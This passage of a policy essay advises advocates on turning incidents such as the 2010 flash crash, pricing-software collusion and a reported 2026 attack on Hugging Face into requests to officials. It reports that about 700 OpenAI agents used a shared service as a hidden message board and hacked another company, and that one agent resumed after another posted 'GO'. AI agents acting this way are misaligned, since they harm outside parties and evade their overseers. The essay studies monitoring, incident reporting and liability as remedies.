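This passage describes the danger that advocates have in mind, and nobody can mistake a market for a war. Hoes and Gilardi's results suggest that such a scenario can raise concern about catastrophe, at least among members of the public while they are answering a questionnaire. This version suits a listener who already works with scenarios, such as a defence planner. Others may dismiss it as science fiction. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Washington Post* article that called existential risk from AI "a purely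 hypothetical risk", and this version offers an official who agrees no evidence to the contrary.

The third version uses both and puts the differences between them:

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell 5 or 6% in minutes while trading programs resold the same contracts to one another. Most of the programs were behaving much as they did on other days, and no firm could see how they would act together. Prices recovered within the hour, perhaps helped by an automatic pause, and the exchanges cancelled the worst trades. But in a dispute between two states' AI agents, the agents could threaten each other, no exchange could pause them both, and nobody could reverse the harm from a blackout. The crash is a reason to test agents together before relying on them, because tests of each one alone could miss the danger, but it is not evidence that a dispute between states' agents is likely.

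The account still includes the recovery, but places it in the middle with its possible cause, followed immediately by a warning that the same rescue might not be available next time. This is as close to "almost a disaster" as the evidence allows, since the evidence does not show that the market narrowly avoided a catastrophe. The official also hears the main objections from the advocate rather than later from an opponent.

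Stating the differences without answering them can make a briefing less persuasive. In 1999 the communication scholar Daniel O'Keefe combined many experiments on messages that mention opposing arguments. These messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones when they also answered the opposing arguments, and less persuasive when they only mentioned them. Few participants were officials, but the lesson seems sensible here. The third version therefore ends with the case for testing agents together, which holds despite the differences.

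The third version is also at least twice as long as either of the others, so readers are more likely to stop halfway. Advocates in a hurry may keep the incident and the scenario and drop the differences between them. *Cooperative AI at the Athens Roundtable 2025* (2025), a short news post by the Cooperative AI Foundation, mentions "escalatory dynamics (such as those seen in market crashes or military conflicts)". Grouping the two is natural in a summary of a day's meetings. In a briefing, an official who knows markets would notice that nobody in the crash threatened anyone, and might then doubt the rest of the document, including claims that are sound.

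Repetition also risks alarm fatigue. If every new incident ends with the gas field, officials will hear the same warning many times without seeing the catastrophe. They would not necessarily stop listening. When two hurricanes threatened the coast of the Carolinas in 1996, the researchers Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter found little sign that the first false alarm had made residents ignore the second. But those residents could see a storm on the weather map, and officials warned about AI agents have nothing similar to look at. It would be prudent to save the full warning for incidents in which the interaction between agents did real damage, and to treat the others as ordinary news.

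For a written briefing to an official with no background in the subject, the third version is the best default, mainly because it is the most accurate and gives an opponent the least to expose. That is a judgement about honesty and reputation, since nobody has demonstrated that it persuades officials better. If there is time for only two sentences, an advocate can still include one difference:

In 2010, trading programs that were mostly behaving as usual helped turn a market decline into a crash. An exchange was able to pause the trading, but no single authority could pause the AI agents of two hostile states.

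## Turning an incident into a policy request

An official who accepts that interacting AI agents can do harm will next ask what to do about it. A remedy must address the mechanism that caused the harm, and somebody must have the power to apply it. Advocates are tempted instead to propose whatever people remember best about the incident, such as a circuit breaker after the flash crash.

### When a circuit breaker would help

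A halt in a feedback loop helps if something changes while it lasts. During the halt in Chicago, buyers returned. Pausing the two booksellers' pricing programs for a week would only have delayed the textbook's $23 million price by a week, because both programs would have resumed with the same rules and from the same prices. To help in a loop like this, a halt has to bring in a person who will change a rule.

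In a case of collusion, a halt could make matters worse. In the simulated market that Fish and colleagues used, two sellers could both charge 1.92 instead of the competitive 1.47, and the most tempting price cut was to 1.66, a drop of 13.5%. Suppose a regulator blocked any single price change of more than 10%. Two pricing programs could still raise their prices from 1.47 to 1.92 in about 14 steps of 2%, but the rule would block the cut to 1.66. A seller could cut its price gradually, but its rival would then have time to react, and the threat of that reaction is what discourages price cuts. A competition authority that watches prices over months would be more useful. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025), a proposal for governing AI in finance, includes a similar idea, in which the regulator runs agents that look for collusive or destabilising patterns across a whole sector.

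In a conflict driven by threats, a pause mostly postpones the deadline. Suppose the two states in the gas-field dispute agree that their agents will stop for three days if talks break down. The threat to cut off electricity on Friday becomes a threat to cut it off on Monday, and both agents are still bound by their commitments. The pause is useful only if officials can release one of the agents from its commitment, or if the two sides use the time to show each other how strong they really are.

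A better request would be for each state to keep an official who can cancel any threat its agent makes. This is hard to get because a threat that someone can cancel is easier to defy, so a state with such an official is at a disadvantage against one without. A government could reasonably refuse to do this alone, so the request belongs in negotiations between states.

### Petrol prices and Article 73

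Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. The European Commission drafted guidance on this duty and took comments until 7 November 2025, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Fernández Ashman and colleagues sent a submission and published their case in January 2026.

They cited German fuel prices when asking the Commission to recognise that harm can come from several systems interacting. They cited the flash crash when asking that reports cover harm that builds up over several events. They also asked that whistleblowers and outsiders, such as academics, be able to report incidents, but did not tie this request to any particular case.

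The fuel prices are a good example for the first request. Margins rose where competing stations had all adopted pricing software, so there was no single faulty system to name if a report required one. But neither the fuel prices nor the flash crash would have been reportable, even if the Commission had granted everything the article asked for.

The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring and the safety of critical infrastructure, but not setting petrol prices or trading shares. The harm would also have to meet the definition of serious, which covers death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025). An extra 2.2 cents a litre is hard to fit into any of these categories, and most of the prices that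 fell in the flash crash had recovered by three o'clock.

Fernández Ashman and colleagues also mention a hypothetical case that would fit, in which someone feeds false data to networked AI systems that control a power grid and causes a series of blackouts. An advocate can use the petrol stations as evidence that harm can arise even when no single system is faulty, and the grid, labelled as hypothetical, as an example of the kind of event the law is meant to address.

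The Commission could grant the first request fairly easily. The Act refers to a malfunction of "an AI system", in the singular, but includes malfunctions that "directly or indirectly" lead to harm, which leaves room for a system that did damage only in combination with another. The draft's examples, which the law firm Hunton lists, include misclassifications, drops in accuracy, downtime and unexpected behaviour. The Commission could add an example with two systems in a paragraph. The request to cover "non-physical" harm is more ambitious. Some of that harm may come under fundamental rights, but guidance can only explain the Act's list of harms, not add to it.

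The timetable in the January article is out of date. Fernández Ashman and colleagues expected the guidelines to bind companies from August 2026, but in May 2026 the European Commission's website still had only the draft. An EU package of amendments then postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review in July. In September, an online copy of *Article 73* of the EU AI Act still listed 2 August 2026 as its starting date, so the reporting duty may formally have begun, but it can have little effect before the rules for high-risk systems apply. Advocates therefore probably have more time than they thought, but they should check for a final version of the guidelines before repeating the request.

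### The Bank of England's speech

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned at the European Central Bank's annual forum in June 2026 that trading agents responding alike to the same trigger "could amplify volatility in stress" (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). She made this warning without mentioning the flash crash. She acknowledged that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though she thought this could change quickly.

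Breeden then described experiments with the German central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements. The experiments are meant to find out which design features make agents herd. She suggested that this work could also explore remedies, such as safeguards "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" that would limit or stop trading across a market, and building public policy objectives into the agents' goals.

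It makes sense to run the experiments before choosing a remedy. In *Ex Machina*, the mutual-fund experiment, whether language models reasoned alike depended on the information they had. If that holds in real markets, a rule about how firms design their agents could miss part of the cause.

The 2010 flash crash would have been an awkward example for Breeden. She was worried about agents that all do the same thing, whereas the trading programs in the crash had different jobs. Requiring firms to use a variety of AI models might reduce the danger she described, but the programs in 2010 were already varied.

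She did cite one real incident, the faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024, as part of an argument that banks need to recover quickly. She used it only to show that a repair can itself disrupt the firms that install it, which the incident proves on its own.

Some press accounts made stronger claims than the speech did. Constantin (2026) is headlined *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*, but the speech used the phrase "market meltdowns" when describing the purpose of a trading halt. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, read the speech as a signal that finance needs its own AI rules, and as a possible change of position by the Bank, which had for years called existing rules sufficient. In the speech, Breeden said that more sophisticated frameworks "may be needed".

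No particular incident seems to have prompted the Bank of England's work. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) shows that the Bank was already testing for herding in April, when it rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that it was waiting to see what happened.

### Requests that cover every kind of agent

Other groups have started from the whole problem and not from one incident. On 2 September 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation announced a memo based on a workshop in Paris with the Brookings Institution, an American research institute. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* lists five areas for action:

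- identifying agents, for example through standard IDs and registries
- testing how agents behave with other systems
- monitoring them continuously, with automatic containment
- reporting incidents before they spread
- rewarding good behaviour through liability, insurance and procurement rules

*When AI Agents Meet* (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2026), the notice for a seminar on who should carry out each action, reports that the workshop brought together 40 experts. The memo's announcement mentions lessons from financial markets, self-driving cars and legal systems, but does not link an incident to any of the five areas. An advocate who takes one of these areas to an official has to find a suitable incident.

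A request to test agents together is the easiest to support, because the flash crash, the petrol stations and the booksellers' programs are all evidence for it. Advocates of automatic containment can cite the Chicago pause, provided they also mention the trading halts of 2015. For reporting, the best example is probably the message-board activity that an OpenAI team noticed in late May, about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, because outsiders might have recognised it as a warning.

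Agent IDs have weaker support. The idea appeared in the 2025 Tech Policy Press article that compared AI agents to merchant ships, but ships carry trackers because their owners generally want others to see them. In July 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion five days before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible. IDs might have shortened that gap, but the agents were using other people's login details and could have hidden their IDs too.

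*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, published on 10 August 2026, helps identify who could act on a request. The Gradient Institute wrote it for Australia's industry department. Its opening argument is based on how fast organisations are adopting agents and on an international scientific report, not on an incident. It makes no policy recommendations and does not commit the government to anything, so citing it as Australian policy would be inaccurate.

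One framework sorts multi-agent systems into three tiers by how much governance the agents share. In the first, one organisation controls every agent. In the second, several organisations have agreed on rules for a shared environment. In the third, agents interact on public infrastructure with no central authority. With each tier, it becomes harder for any one organisation to apply the controls alone.

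The incidents in earlier sections fit this scale fairly easily. OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so it could have changed the test, the monitoring or the agents themselves. The trading programs of 2010 belonged to many firms but used exchanges with common rules, which is why the exchanges could impose a pause. The gas field belongs in the third tier, or beyond it, since the two states are hostile. If an advocate uses a first-tier incident to support a third-tier request, the official will probably reply that the developer should fix its own systems.

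### What followed the attack on Hugging Face

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible for the attack, two members of the House unveiled a "kill switch" bill. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) presented the bill as following the attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading AI firms to slow or shut down models it considers too dangerous. Two days is a short time to write a bill, so the attack may have influenced its timing more than its contents. The power would have been of little use in July, because OpenAI itself did not know about the attack for roughly a week.

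The Stop Rogue AI Act followed on 3 September. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) linked it to the attack and other recent incidents. The bill would give NIST, the federal standards institute, a year to write standards for using agents securely. Organisations would keep a running inventory of their agents, as well as logs that nobody could secretly alter. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, although the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. An inventory covers only a firm's own agents, but the logs could help an investigator who obtained them from both sides of an interaction.

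Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry on 9 September with a letter to OpenAI's chief executive. He cited "new, disturbing evidence" about the attack, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026). ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026) reports that senators from both parties sent the company their own questions.

At a hearing on 30 September, Hawley's subcommittee learned that the agents had worked together. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, described the message board to the senators. The proposed remedies were nevertheless about developers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, asked for independent evaluations, stronger monitoring and continued access to models' written reasoning. The law professor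 Paul Ohm suggested strict liability, which requires no proof of intent or carelessness, for agents that injure people or damage critical infrastructure.

Hawley wanted companies to be liable for the damage their agents cause, which put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). The next day he and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) says the act could make companies that build or run agents civilly and criminally liable when those agents hack. Hawley had argued for such a law at a hearing largely about the attack, so the connection between the attack and the bill is fairly direct.

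Liability could give a developer a reason to monitor how its own agents interact, since it would have to pay for the damage they cause. Liability works less well when the agents belong to different companies. *AI Rogue Agents Raise Liability Questions for Tech Companies* (Keith, 2026) describes a congressional panel in October where experts discussed negligence claims, which require proof that one party's failure caused the injury. That is hard to show when two agents did the damage together. The panel also considered compulsory insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act, which covers nuclear accidents. A shared fund could pay victims before anyone settles which agent was at fault.

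The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) investigation became public at the end of September. Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so advocates should not claim that the attack prompted it.

The White House accord of 29 September is less closely tied to a specific incident. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) places it amid rising concern about AI safety. Its six signatories agreed to four layers of control: safeguards on their models, an internal team to check the safeguards, an outside auditor, and a board committee. The accord's stated aims include preventing models from hacking. But all four layers sit inside a single company or report to it, whereas *The Agentic Regulator* assigns one of its four layers to a regulator that can see several firms at once. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to set standards. They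 could use those meetings to agree on how their agents should treat one another, although Crowell & Moring warn that the meetings may raise antitrust concerns.

On 4 October President Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, and gave it 120 days to report. Gold (2026) reported in mid-October, in *White House's AI task force gets to work*, that the task force had adopted its charter. The charter would have the group consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches, hacking and attempts to get round safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

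When Jay Clayton, the head of the task force, explained this proposal on 17 October, his example was not the attack on Hugging Face but a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) describes the proposal as following several incidents that summer. Its account of the visa applications doesn't suggest that the agents needed one another.

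By November, attention had begun to spread to other dangers. On 18 November, two senators wrote to Clayton asking for security standards for autonomous agents. *US senators warn White House that AI-enabled cyber threats are outpacing defences* (2026) quotes their view that the country cannot "rely on individual companies" to solve the problem. Their letter comes closer than the accord to making a case for common rules, but it was about cyberattacks and software flaws. Maggie Hassan, who will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January 2027, is also planning hearings. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) traces these to a test in which government investigators got chatbots to plan attacks, which concerns people misusing AI.

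None of these American measures, as described, sets rules for how different developers' agents should interact. Technical guidance covers multi-agent risk more directly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that a NIST request for information on agent security treats multi-agent threats as a separate kind of risk. It also reports that Singapore's framework for AI agents covers cascading effects among them, and that a Chinese standards report includes "conflict deadlock". The passage describing this work does not attribute any of it to an incident.

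The politicians were mostly right to focus on developers, since one company ran all the agents. They focused less on the message board, though a developer could check every agent separately, satisfy its auditor and still miss what the agents were passing to one another. The attack is good evidence for requiring developers to test and monitor their own agents as a group, but weaker evidence for rules between companies or states.

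### A one-page briefing

The task force's report is due in early February 2027, if the 120 days run from the announcement. The task force is already considering mandatory incident reports, so an advocate could ask it to decide what those reports should contain.

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Incident | In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep apart used a shared service as a message board. About 700 joined an attack on another company, Hugging Face. The figures come from METR's report of 26 August, which relied on data from OpenAI. |
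| Mechanism | Agents acted on one another's messages. One had paused because it doubted that it should run code on Hugging Face's systems, and it continued after another agent posted "GO". |
| Main difference from the feared case | One company ran all these agents and could change or stop them. Agents acting for rival states could threaten each other, and no single authority could stop both. |
| Claim | A report that examines one agent at a time can miss how an incident happened. |
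| Request | Every compulsory incident report should state how many agents took part, who ran them and how they communicated. It should also state how many similar agents were running at the time. Developers should keep the messages for investigators. |
| Evidence that would change this advice | A repeat of the test in which agents that cannot communicate do about as much damage, or two years of reports in which the answers never help to explain an incident. |

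The request is modest because the claim behind it is modest, and the request does not depend on why the agents attacked. The question about similar agents would let officials calculate an incident rate. The questions would also fit into the reporting template that accompanies the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73.

An official may fairly object that a report arrives after the damage, and that a company can only report what it has noticed. If the official wants something preventive, the same incident supports testing agents in groups before a developer relies on them. Such testing costs more than reporting, and someone has to decide how large a group is enough.

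The briefing would not work if the advocate replaced its first row with the German petrol station case. No station suffered a breach and the software apparently did what its owners wanted, so no company would have filed a report, however well designed the form was. The request would have to go to a competition authority instead.
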